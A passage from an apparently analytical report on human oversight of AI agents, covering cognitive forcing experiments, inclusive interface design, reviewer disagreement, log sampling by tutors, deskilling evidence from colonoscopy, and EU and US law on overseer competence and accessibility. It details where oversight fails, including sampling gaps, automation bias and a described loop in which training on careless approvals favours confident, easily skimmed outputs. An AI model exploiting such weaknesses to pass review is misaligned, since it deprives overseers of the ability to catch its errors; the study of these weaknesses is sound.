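The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low need, and could widen the gap between the groups. The evidence for this is weak. Both groups improved significantly at finding the ingredient, by 21 and 17 percentage points. Only the high group improved significantly at getting both choices right, but that doesn't establish that the groups differ. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the difference between their gains on this second measure at 6 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so the true difference could be zero.

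Surprisingly, the bottom row shows that with ordinary explanations, people who enjoyed thinking hard followed the AI's mistakes more often than the others, who made more mistakes of their own instead. Those who enjoyed thinking hard also trusted and liked the forcing designs less, while the others' ratings didn't change significantly. This complicates any plan to let people choose their own level of friction, because the people who benefit from it may be the ones who turn it off.

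Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on work closer to an agent's. They asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a flawed plan. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps of the plan. A second had to say how the result would change if an important step changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

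People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and they found the exercise less demanding than doing both. But the difference in how often they accepted flawed work was statistically significant only against the group that considered changed steps. It was not significant against the group with no exercise, the comparison that matters most to a designer. Reviewers rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, so their preferences did not match the results.

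The result reverses when the paper adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, the odds of an accurate judgement for people who examined assumptions were 0.45 times those for people with no exercise. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the contradiction. The analysis may have counted wrong judgements where it should have counted right ones, since it also makes the flawed tasks look easier than the flawless ones, the opposite of the raw results. If so, the exercise helped more than the raw comparison suggests. Until somebody settles this, the study is weak support for any particular design.

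Need for cognition had only a marginal association with accuracy in that analysis. The association was clearer in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which studied people who could ask an AI assistant for help while learning. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about half the odds of asking the assistant to answer a question outright (an odds ratio of 0.52). If people with a given score did this half the time, people scoring one point higher would do it about a third of the time. This finding is about how people use help, so it doesn't show that people with a higher need for cognition catch more errors in an agent's work.

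Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter cognitive forcing for people with a low need for cognition. At work, this would mean giving employees a personality questionnaire and then giving some of them a slower interface, based on a group difference that may not exist. Applying forcing to risky actions for everyone would avoid this. Their other suggestion, to use forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision, also supports this approach.

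### Five problem-solving styles

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) is a method for finding parts of a product that work badly for people with certain problem-solving styles. Its five styles are statistically associated with gender, but evaluators assess the product against the styles, regardless of any individual user's gender. The last column of the table illustrates how each style might apply to oversight.

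| Style | Range | How an oversight screen might fail people at one end |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | Averse to tolerant | It doesn't state whether a deletion is reversible, so a cautious person refuses harmless ones |
| Confidence with computers | Lower to higher | An unclear error leads someone to blame themselves and not the agent |
| Motivation | Getting the task done to enjoying technology | Only people who explore the settings find the permission controls |
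| Information processing | Comprehensive to selective | It has a one-line summary and no way to see the rest |
| Learning | Step by step to tinkering | It has a stop control but no instructions for using it |

A design team uses three invented people: "Abi", who has the styles at one end of each range, "Tim", who has those at the other, and "Pat", who has a mixture. The team walks through a task and asks at each step whether Abi, for example, would know what to aim for, take the right action, and be able to tell that it had worked. If the answer is no because of Abi's style, the team has found what *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) calls an inclusivity bug. For the office manager's agent, the team might discover that Abi would press "refuse" and wrongly believe that the whole run had stopped.

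Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed three teams that used the method on their own AI products. One product warned grape growers about frost. Its chart had one line for the temperature at which a tenth of the crop would die and another for the forecast low, with red diamonds where they crossed. Growers had to use the chart to decide whether to pay for expensive protection. Someone with little background in mathematics might not know how to do that, even if the prediction was accurate.

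The teams found 83 instances of six types of bug and designed fixes for 47 of them. Because the teams predicted the problems by imagining the personas, the count shows that the method gives designers plenty to work on, but not that real users would run into these problems. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hamid and colleagues in which real people used an AI-powered game before and after a GenderMag redesign. The redesigned version was more inclusive both by problem-solving style and by gender.

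Survey evidence also indicates that the styles matter to people's experience of AI. *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 16 experiments with 1,016 people on AI features in office software. The original analysis had found that people generally preferred products that followed a set of design guidelines. Separating participants by style revealed 112 patterns that the averages had hidden. Some of these could be due to chance, because the analysis covered 16 experiments, five styles and several ratings in each. The experiments also measured how people felt about a product, and people can still miss errors when using an interface they like.

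The method assumes that a design that works for both Abi and Tim will work for everyone in between. This is a sensible starting point, but one person can be cautious about risk and still love to tinker. For oversight, the method is probably most useful for listing problems to test with real overseers and planted errors. A team could then test whether adding "you can undo this for 30 days" to a prompt helps cautious overseers catch more errors or only reassures them.

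### Who notices which harms

Anyone would call a missing refund an error, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a message is insulting or dangerous. Suppose the office manager's agent drafts an email to a supplier abroad with a phrase that is a slur in the supplier's dialect. An overseer who doesn't know the dialect will approve the email, however carefully they read it.

The DICES dataset, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues published in 2023, records disagreements among raters about the safety of conversations between people and a chatbot. One part contains 350 conversations, each rated by more than 100 people in the United States, and another contains 990 conversations rated by people in the United States and India. Most safety datasets have too few ratings per item to distinguish differences between groups from differences between individuals. Using the DICES data, Homan, Serapio-García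 and colleagues (2023) found that race and gender combined to affect safety ratings, most clearly among South Asian and East Asian women.

Averaging ratings can hide differences between groups of overseers. Suppose that 100 people rate a reply. Eight of the ten raters from one community call it unsafe, and so do nine of the other 90. In total, 17 per cent object, so a majority vote passes the reply as safe. If the interface or the hiring process keeps that community out, the figure falls to 10 per cent and nobody can see that the community's objections are missing. With a single overseer, the outcome depends entirely on who has the job.

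Background is still a poor predictor of what any one person will notice. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found that adding demographic details did not significantly improve predictions of how individual people would label toxic comments. This is consistent with the group differences in DICES, because two groups can differ on average while their members vary widely. One overseer from each group therefore can't represent everyone in it.

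These raters also read finished conversations and answer a question about safety. People overseeing agents have to notice the problem themselves, often among hundreds of routine steps, so differences in background could matter more, or could matter little because few overseers are paying close attention. A practical compromise would be to record disagreement between reviewers instead of settling it by vote, and to send messages meant for a particular community to someone who knows it.

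### Language and literacy

Few studies have examined overseers who work in a second language or read with difficulty. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Pal and colleagues in which native English speakers were more satisfied with voice assistants than non-native speakers. The difference in satisfaction suggests a barrier but doesn't show how it affects error detection.

Plain wording would presumably help both groups. Yan's prompts were in ordinary language, but no participants saw the same actions as raw commands, so the experiment can't show how much the wording contributed to the fairly high catch rate.

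If a model translates both the agent's report and the approval prompt, a translation error can hide a mistake in the agent's work. For example, a careless translation might use the same word for "archive" and "delete", and the overseer would have no reason to doubt it. Keeping file names, amounts and dates in their original form beside the translation would at least give the overseer something to compare.

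## Reviewing AI work over months

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two. Someone whose job is to check an AI system's work may do it every week for months, usually by reading logs afterwards. The eight university tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's chats did this for three months. A better interface made the work less dull, but it couldn't make up for feedback that led to no changes. Long use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need, although the best evidence for this comes from medicine and is mixed.

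### From a sample of logs to a change in the system

Reviewers first choose a sample of logs, because there are usually too many to read. They mark faults and describe what the system should have done. Their work protects people only after somebody decides which comments to act on and changes the system's instructions, its permissions or the model itself.

The assistant in that study, by Faas and colleagues, helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The eight tutors who reviewed its work also taught weekly classes and graded exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant had behaved.

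The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant over the term. If each of these was one conversation, and every tutor read five a week for 12 weeks without any overlap, the group read 480 of them, or 19 per cent. The chance that a random sample includes at least one example of a fault is:

chance = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

Here s is the share of conversations that reviewers read and k is the number of conversations with the fault. A fault that occurs once has a 19 per cent chance of appearing in the tutors' sample, and a fault that occurs ten times has an 88 per cent chance. Reviewers must also notice the fault. If they noticed it in only 39 per cent of the faulty conversations they read, the rate for silent defects in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, they would have a 54 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs ten times.

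Later review is therefore much better at finding repeated errors than isolated ones. A reviewer would probably miss a single wrongly deleted invoice, but would have many chances to notice that an agent treats every monthly bill as a duplicate.

A fault can continue long after someone finds it. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before they affected students, so the researchers used the comments to change the assistant only once, in week 9. They turned the most common complaints into new instructions, mainly to keep explanations short and give less away in hints. Comments from the first week therefore had no effect on the assistant for about eight weeks, and comments from the last few weeks changed nothing during the course.

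At an average of 208 interactions a week, a fault in 5 per cent of them (a hypothetical figure) would have occurred about 83 times in those eight weeks. The lecturer's caution was still reasonable, because a bad correction would have reached all 159 students at once.

### Five features of good oversight work

Faas and colleagues judged the tutors' work using SMART (stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable), a model from organisational psychology. Some of the same researchers had earlier applied the model to oversight interfaces in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* by asking people to design their own.

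That project ran workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading, in four groups of three, two from computer science and two from psychology. They first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Most began by regrading every answer themselves. They found this slow and frustrating, and afterwards thought it better to concentrate on a subset, such as answers with full marks or no marks, or students who had narrowly failed.

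Which subset people checked affected how they felt about the work. One participant looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another checked answers with full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away: "I screwed them up." Reviewers who can choose what to check may drift towards corrections that feel kind and leave the opposite errors uncorrected.

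In a second session, the groups drew their ideal interfaces on paper. The table matches some of their ideas to the five features.

| Feature | What it means for an overseer | What the groups drew |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | The work is varied and has a purpose | Filters for unusual answers, and a separate area for students close to failing |
| Mastery | The overseer understands the AI and their own role, and can see how well they are doing | The AI's average certainty for each type of exercise, and figures showing how a correction changed the marks |
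| Autonomous | The overseer can decide when and how to work | A place to save answers for later, and a choice of what to review |
| Relational | The overseer has contact with colleagues and with the people affected | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers, and encouraging comments for students |
| Tolerable | The workload is manageable and the duties don't conflict | Progress bars and reminders to take a break |

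Two groups left out a button for accepting each mark because it would have drawn them back into grading everything. This is a sensible way to tell overseers what their job is, but the record then looks the same for an answer that somebody read and found correct as for one that nobody opened.

Two groups gave the AI a personality, and one of them made it a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. The paper warns that such features may satisfy a need for company but also make people rely on the AI too much. None of these designs was built, so the workshops show what graders wanted and not what would help them catch errors.

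### What changed for the tutors

By the first of two workshops with the tutors, after six weeks, they had described the oversight task as tiring, boring and tedious. They had only a few complaints about their freedom, such as having too few options when judging a conversation, and could manage the workload. Their main problems were repetition, uncertainty about whether their comments had any effect, and little connection with students or each other. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

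| Change | What it did | How it went |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the control, though the work was still repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others to discuss | Popular, and one tutor said it created "a sense of community" |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Welcome, but one tutor wanted it more often and in real time |
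| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Little needed without time pressure, but one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student directly | Made corrections more direct, but did little for relationships because students were anonymous and couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Applied the tutors' earlier comments to the assistant's instructions | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but happened only once |

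The filter and peer sharing were the clearest successes. Tutors had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels, and peer sharing gave them an official way to do it. However, when reviewers use the filter to choose conversations that look interesting, their sample can't show how common a fault is. If everyone avoids long conversations, they will also miss faults that appear only in those. A weekly quota could combine a few random conversations with a few that the reviewer picks.

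The questionnaire ratings only partly match what the tutors said. Mastery ratings rose for all but one tutor, whose rating stayed the same, yet in the final workshop all eight were still concerned about whether their feedback made a difference. Ratings for the relational side stayed the same or fell for all but one, even though tutors liked peer sharing. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing. With only eight tutors, either pattern could also be due to chance.

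Faster updates would probably have eased tutors' doubts about their impact. One tutor said catching misbehaviour felt like "a dopamine hit", and tutors expected to mind the repetition less if they could see the assistant improve. An interface could show each reviewer which of their comments led to a change, but only if somebody regularly acts on the comments.

Tutors also didn't know what they were supposed to enforce. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but wanted the opposite in another. A hint that gives too much away for one student may be just enough for another, and nobody had told the tutors how much help was too much. Faas and colleagues argue that no display can solve this, because somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave and take responsibility for that decision. Similarly, an employer can't meaningfully measure reviewers'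 catch rate without first defining what counts as an error.

Two of the possible improvements would bring risks. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant, but reviewers who learn from a system what a good answer looks like may judge it less independently. More contact with students would make the work more meaningful, but it would expose more of what individual students write.

The study followed a single group of eight tutors on one course, seven of them men. All were advanced students in computing-related fields, with an average age of about 25, so their experience may not generalize to nurses or benefits officers who review AI decisions. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when they had more and more other work. They got all six changes at once, and there was no comparison group. The study examined how the work felt to the tutors, not how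 many of the assistant's faults they found, so the case for the filter depends on the plausible assumption that less bored reviewers are more careful.

### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than boredom, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer." To catch an agent's mistakes, people need knowledge of the task, critical judgement and a sense of what the agent is doing. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, these abilities fade without practice, and the agent does much of the work that would keep people in practice. New workers may never acquire these skills.

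Mitchell and colleagues extend this older point by describing a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If tired or unskilled overseers approve whatever reads well, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans make careless approval easier, which produces more misleading approvals. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company treats approval as evidence that the work was right.

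They present the loop as a possibility, and it depends on how a developer uses the approvals. A developer who checks approvals against planted errors or later repairs could break the loop. The claim that skills fade is easier to test. Some of the evidence they cite is only loosely related to oversight, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People who type less of an essay may well show less brain activity while they write, whether or not they have lost any ability.

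They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to follow a plan in progress. The difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to adapt.

### Lost skill in colonoscopy

More direct evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

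In *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors' detection rate in unaided examinations fell after AI arrived at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI's introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all performed by the same 19 experienced doctors. The rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

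Once the AI was in use, the centres randomly assigned patients to an examination with or without it, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. This kept doctors from reserving the AI for difficult or easy patients, but it did not make these patients comparable with those examined before the AI was introduced. Sánchez notes that a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could explain the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors, but factors they didn't measure could still explain it.

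The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. This pattern doesn't help much to identify the cause. The best doctors may have had the most skill to lose, but centres with unusually good results in one period also tend to do less well in the next even when nothing has changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

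| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4%, while also using AI on other patients |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after the AI's removal |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after the AI's removal |

None of the Norwegian differences between the first and last periods was statistically significant. The two studies may both be right, since the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, the loss may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the AI. That would be of little help to people who oversee agents, since they keep using the agents.

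The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a moderate loss, either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is compatible with a fall to roughly 23 per cent. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose anything. And AI can help mostly with finding small growths. In a trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the detection rate for adenomas of 5 millimetres or less from 26.5 to 33.7 per cent. If doctors had stopped looking hard for the smallest growths, a count that starts at 5 millimetres wouldn't show most of the change.

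A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Even if AI caused the fall in the Polish study, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have looked less carefully because they were used to a machine looking for them. The researchers suggest that doctors who use AI continuously can become less motivated and less focused without it, Scientific American reports. Lost skill calls for practice, but doctors who can still do the task and have stopped trying need a reason to pay attention. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told the magazine that "there is no established solution against deskilling right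 now."

Agents might weaken people's skills more than colonoscopy software does. The doctors still handled the camera and judged every image, while an office manager who delegates invoices to an agent may not open one for months. But reading an agent's work closely is also a kind of practice. The colonoscopy studies don't show which effect is larger, because they measured how well doctors found growths, not how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes.

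### Who stays, and whether rotation would help

All eight tutors took part until the end of the term, so the study can't show who would leave such a job, but the weekly meetings give some hints. Tutors mentioned the oversight task less and less as the term went on. One said it "didn't feel like it was the job of a tutor", because the job was to help students, while others enjoyed learning how language models respond. If people like the first tutor leave and people like the others stay, the remaining reviewers might understand the assistant better than they understand its effect on students.

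An inaccessible interface could also lead reviewers to quit. Suppose one tutor needs 10 minutes to review a conversation and another, who uses a screen reader, needs 20. If each must review five conversations a week, the second tutor will spend ten more hours than the first over a 12-week term, on work that many reviewers already find pointless. An employer who looked only at the reviews of those who stayed would not see that others had left.

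Figures on turnover from content moderation and on shifts from control rooms should be applied cautiously to reviewing AI work. Moderators may leave because of violent or sexual material, whereas the tutors were bored by harmless conversations about statistics. A control room needs someone on duty at all times, but a person reading last week's logs can stop whenever their attention fades.

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts that divide long or high-stakes work between several people, and rotation between tasks or between aided and unaided versions of the same task. They don't test any of these on people who oversee agents. Breaks should help with tiredness but can't restore knowledge that someone has stopped using. Rotation into unaided work is more promising for that. The tutors already did unaided work, since they taught and graded every week, and one said that reviewing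 the assistant helped them reflect on their own teaching. The office manager could get similar practice by processing one supplier's invoices by hand each month.

If reviewers rotated frequently, newcomers wouldn't know which faults appeared last month or what became of earlier comments. Reviewers would also be more likely to judge inconsistently unless the organisation had first agreed on what counts as a fault.

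Employers could watch for fading skill by tracking how often reviewers disagree with the system, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. But a falling rate may mean that the reviewer has become careless or that the system has improved. Planting errors for the reviewer to catch can help show which, but only if there are enough of them. The Polish study needed 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of 6 percentage points with reasonable confidence. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors one month and 14 the next may just have been unlucky, so a small office would need many months of results to tell a real decline from chance.

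## What law and standards require

European law will soon require some AI systems to have a competent overseer and a workable interface. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches, and it is unclear whether the interface must work for a disabled overseer.

The main law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

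### Which systems, and from when

The Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, in areas listed in Annex III such as recruitment, education and emergency triage. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The office manager's invoice agent almost certainly isn't high-risk. If the manager used it to rank job applicants, it probably would be, and the office could take on a provider's duties because it changed the agent's purpose.

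The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

The amending regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14, 16 and 26, which contain the main duties on oversight and accessibility, but it changed some of the rules around them. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to justify limiting some of the Act's requirements for Annex I systems. It can limit Article 14, on human oversight, but not Articles 16 or 26.

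A provider that sells the first unit of a model before the duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A triage product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without an interface that meets Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were sold before the duties apply.

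The regulation also weakened Article 4, which covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to "take measures to support" that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Of the duties discussed here, this is the only one likely to apply to the office manager's employer.

### What an overseer must be able to do

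Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

| The overseer must be able to | Part of the interface | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Displays, traces and alerts | How many anomalies an overseer should catch |
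| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings and training material | Whether awareness changes what people accept |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations and evidence | Which explanations work, and for whom |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Override and undo controls | What to do about effects that nobody can reverse |
| Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A "stop" button or similar procedure | How fast it must work, and which states are safe |

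Each of these applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers a lot of discretion. A chatbot that recommends school places and a system that controls a power grid shouldn't need the same stop control. But the phrase also makes it hard for an authority to prove that an interface is inadequate.

The duty on automation bias seems the weakest. Participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues knew that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, but they still failed to resolve 61 per cent of the silent defects. A provider could add a sentence about over-reliance to the manual and argue that it had made overseers aware. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, goes further and calls for mechanisms that help an overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", in the text published by the law firm Mishcon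 de Reya. Recitals guide interpretation but don't create duties.

The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 "naively" assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is feasible. They are right that some actions can't be reversed and that an agent may have no safe state to return to. Their doubts about kill switches are less convincing. They argue that somebody has to anticipate the events that trigger one, but that is true only of automatic switches, since a person can press a stop button for a reason nobody foresaw.

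### What the deployer must do

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). These requirements cover some of what an interface can't supply, such as an employee's permission to press the stop button. The Act doesn't define "support", which could plausibly include enough time, a colleague to consult or a screen reader.

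Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs make later review possible, but Article 26 doesn't require anyone to read a sample of them.

Gardhouse and colleagues probably overstate the case when they say that deployers don't have to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) leaves them free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which seems to imply that they will implement those measures. But if the instructions only recommend that a trained person monitor the system, the deployer can comply without much effort.

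### Does the accessibility duty reach the overseer?

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act had no binding accessibility duty. In *Ensure accessibility requirements for all AI* (2022), the European Disability Forum objected that the proposal offered only voluntary codes of conduct for systems that weren't high-risk. Article 16(l) of the final Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16*, requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems meet accessibility requirements in accordance with two older directives. For other systems, the Act still relies on voluntary codes.

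Directive 2016/2102 covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies. Directive 2019/882, known as the European Accessibility Act, covers a list of mostly consumer products and services, including computers, ticket machines, banking and online shops. The technical detail is in a European standard, EN 301 549. Its 2021 version adopts the WCAG 2.1 criteria for web pages and adapts most of them to other software, so it is useful for agents that run in a desktop program or a terminal. The standard is voluntary, but following it is the usual way to show that a public website complies.

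Neither directive mentions people who oversee AI, so the scope of Article 16(l) is open to interpretation. On a narrow reading, it applies only to systems that the directives already cover. The law firm Hogan Lovells takes this view in its publication *EU AI Act*, citing consumer devices, self-service terminals and services such as transport booking as examples. Under this reading, a bank's loan system would need an accessible page for customers, but the screen where an employee reviews its decisions might not be accessible at all.

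A wider reading of Article 16(l) would include the overseer's screen. The article refers to the whole high-risk system, and Article 14 treats the overseer's interface as part of that system's design. *Recital 80*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for full and equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies", which includes overseers. Under the narrow reading, Article 16(l) would also add little beyond a second penalty for breaking existing rules.

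The narrow reading still seems more likely to prevail, because "in accordance with" the directives naturally includes their limits on scope. Courts haven't decided the question because the duty doesn't apply yet. Under the narrow reading, the result may depend on details unrelated to oversight. Directive 2016/2102 covers public bodies' internal websites, except older ones that haven't been substantially revised since September 2019. A public hospital's browser-based oversight screen would therefore probably have to be accessible, but the same screen in a desktop program might not.

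Enforcement of Article 16's accessibility requirement may also be weaker than enforcement of Article 14. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits this assessment to the requirements in one section, which contains Article 14 but not Article 16. So it seems a system could pass without anyone checking whether it works with a screen reader. Authorities could still fine a provider that breaches Article 16 up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

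### Standards still in draft

Standards are meant to turn Article 14's general wording into requirements that engineers can build to and test. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act.

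Its standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published it in August 2026 for comments until 7 October. The table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), suggests the draft covers many of the problems the Act leaves open. Some clauses deal with how quickly an overseer must react, overload, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Separate clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state.

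One clause, "Testing for automation bias", comes closer to measuring an overseer's performance than anything in Article 14, but it is less than a page long. No heading mentions accessibility or disability, although a clause could cover them without naming them in its title.

Objections to such gaps may have to wait until a standard is revised. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up their late AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, they skip the final vote and leave comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18229-3, the first version could be published without a correction even if a disability organisation points out in October 2026 that the draft ignores screen-reader users.

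The international bodies ISO and IEC are also preparing guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. The draft listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025) was open for comments until February 2026. The guidance can help an organisation plan its oversight, but following it wouldn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

### How US law differs

US law is clearer about disabled staff but covers oversight less fully. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that gives disabled employees access to information comparable to that of their colleagues. The requirement covers software that the public never sees, so it would apply to an overseer's screen in a federally run veterans' hospital.

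There are exceptions for undue burden and national security systems, and if no product fully meets the standards, an agency can buy the one that meets them best. The standards are also dated, since they rely on WCAG 2.0, which came out before the criterion on status messages. Separate rules on how software communicates with assistive technology impose some of the same requirements as that criterion.

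The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires private employers with at least 15 workers to make reasonable accommodations for a qualified disabled employee unless this would cause undue hardship. But an employer often can't change the software it buys. It might instead pay for a reader, add assistive software, or give the oversight task to somebody else if it is a minor part of the job. With the last option, the employee might keep their job but would no longer oversee the AI system.

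Congress has not passed a general equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. US law could therefore give a blind employee equal access to an interface that is too poorly designed for anyone to oversee an AI system with.

### A blind clinician and a triage system

A public hospital in the EU might buy a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency and assign a blind clinician to oversee it. Annex III lists emergency triage, so the duties for a newly launched product would apply from December 2027. If the system is also a high-risk medical device, it would go through the assessment procedure for devices, but the amending regulation doesn't state which of the two starting dates applies.

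| | The maker (provider) | The hospital (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Must design it so that people can understand, override and halt the system | Must use the system according to the instructions |
| Overseer | Must identify oversight measures for the hospital to take, if it doesn't build them all in | Must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
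| Accessibility | Must meet Article 16(l), at least where the two directives already apply | Must make reasonable accommodation for the clinician under EU employment law |
| Purchase | – | Must normally take disabled staff into account in its specifications, under EU procurement law |

The last two duties come from outside the AI Act, and they may protect the clinician better than Article 16(l) does. The EU's procurement directive explicitly covers the buyer's own staff, so the hospital could refuse a system that doesn't work with a screen reader before the clinician has to use it. The duty to accommodate also makes it harder for the hospital to avoid the problem by giving the work to a sighted colleague, though the duty doesn't apply if the burden would be disproportionate.

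An accessible system might still be hard to oversee. Suppose the screen shows a heart-rate graph for each of 30 patients, with the 60 readings behind each graph in a properly labelled table. A clinician whose screen reader takes two seconds per reading would need two minutes per patient, or an hour for the whole list. A sighted colleague could notice a rising heart rate at a glance. The table might satisfy every accessibility criterion, but a patient whom the system had ranked too low could be in danger by the time the clinician found them. A line of text such as "rose from 80 to 120 in 40 minutes" would probably help more than the table.

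No rule expressly requires the maker or the hospital to find out whether the clinician notices wrongly ranked patients, or whether screen-reader users notice fewer of them than their colleagues do. The EU AI Act makes providers test high-risk systems against metrics they have set in advance, but it doesn't require them to include the share of errors that overseers catch. The hospital must train the clinician but doesn't have to check for either problem. An authority could demand such evidence if it interpreted "effectively overseen" in Article 14 as requiring it.

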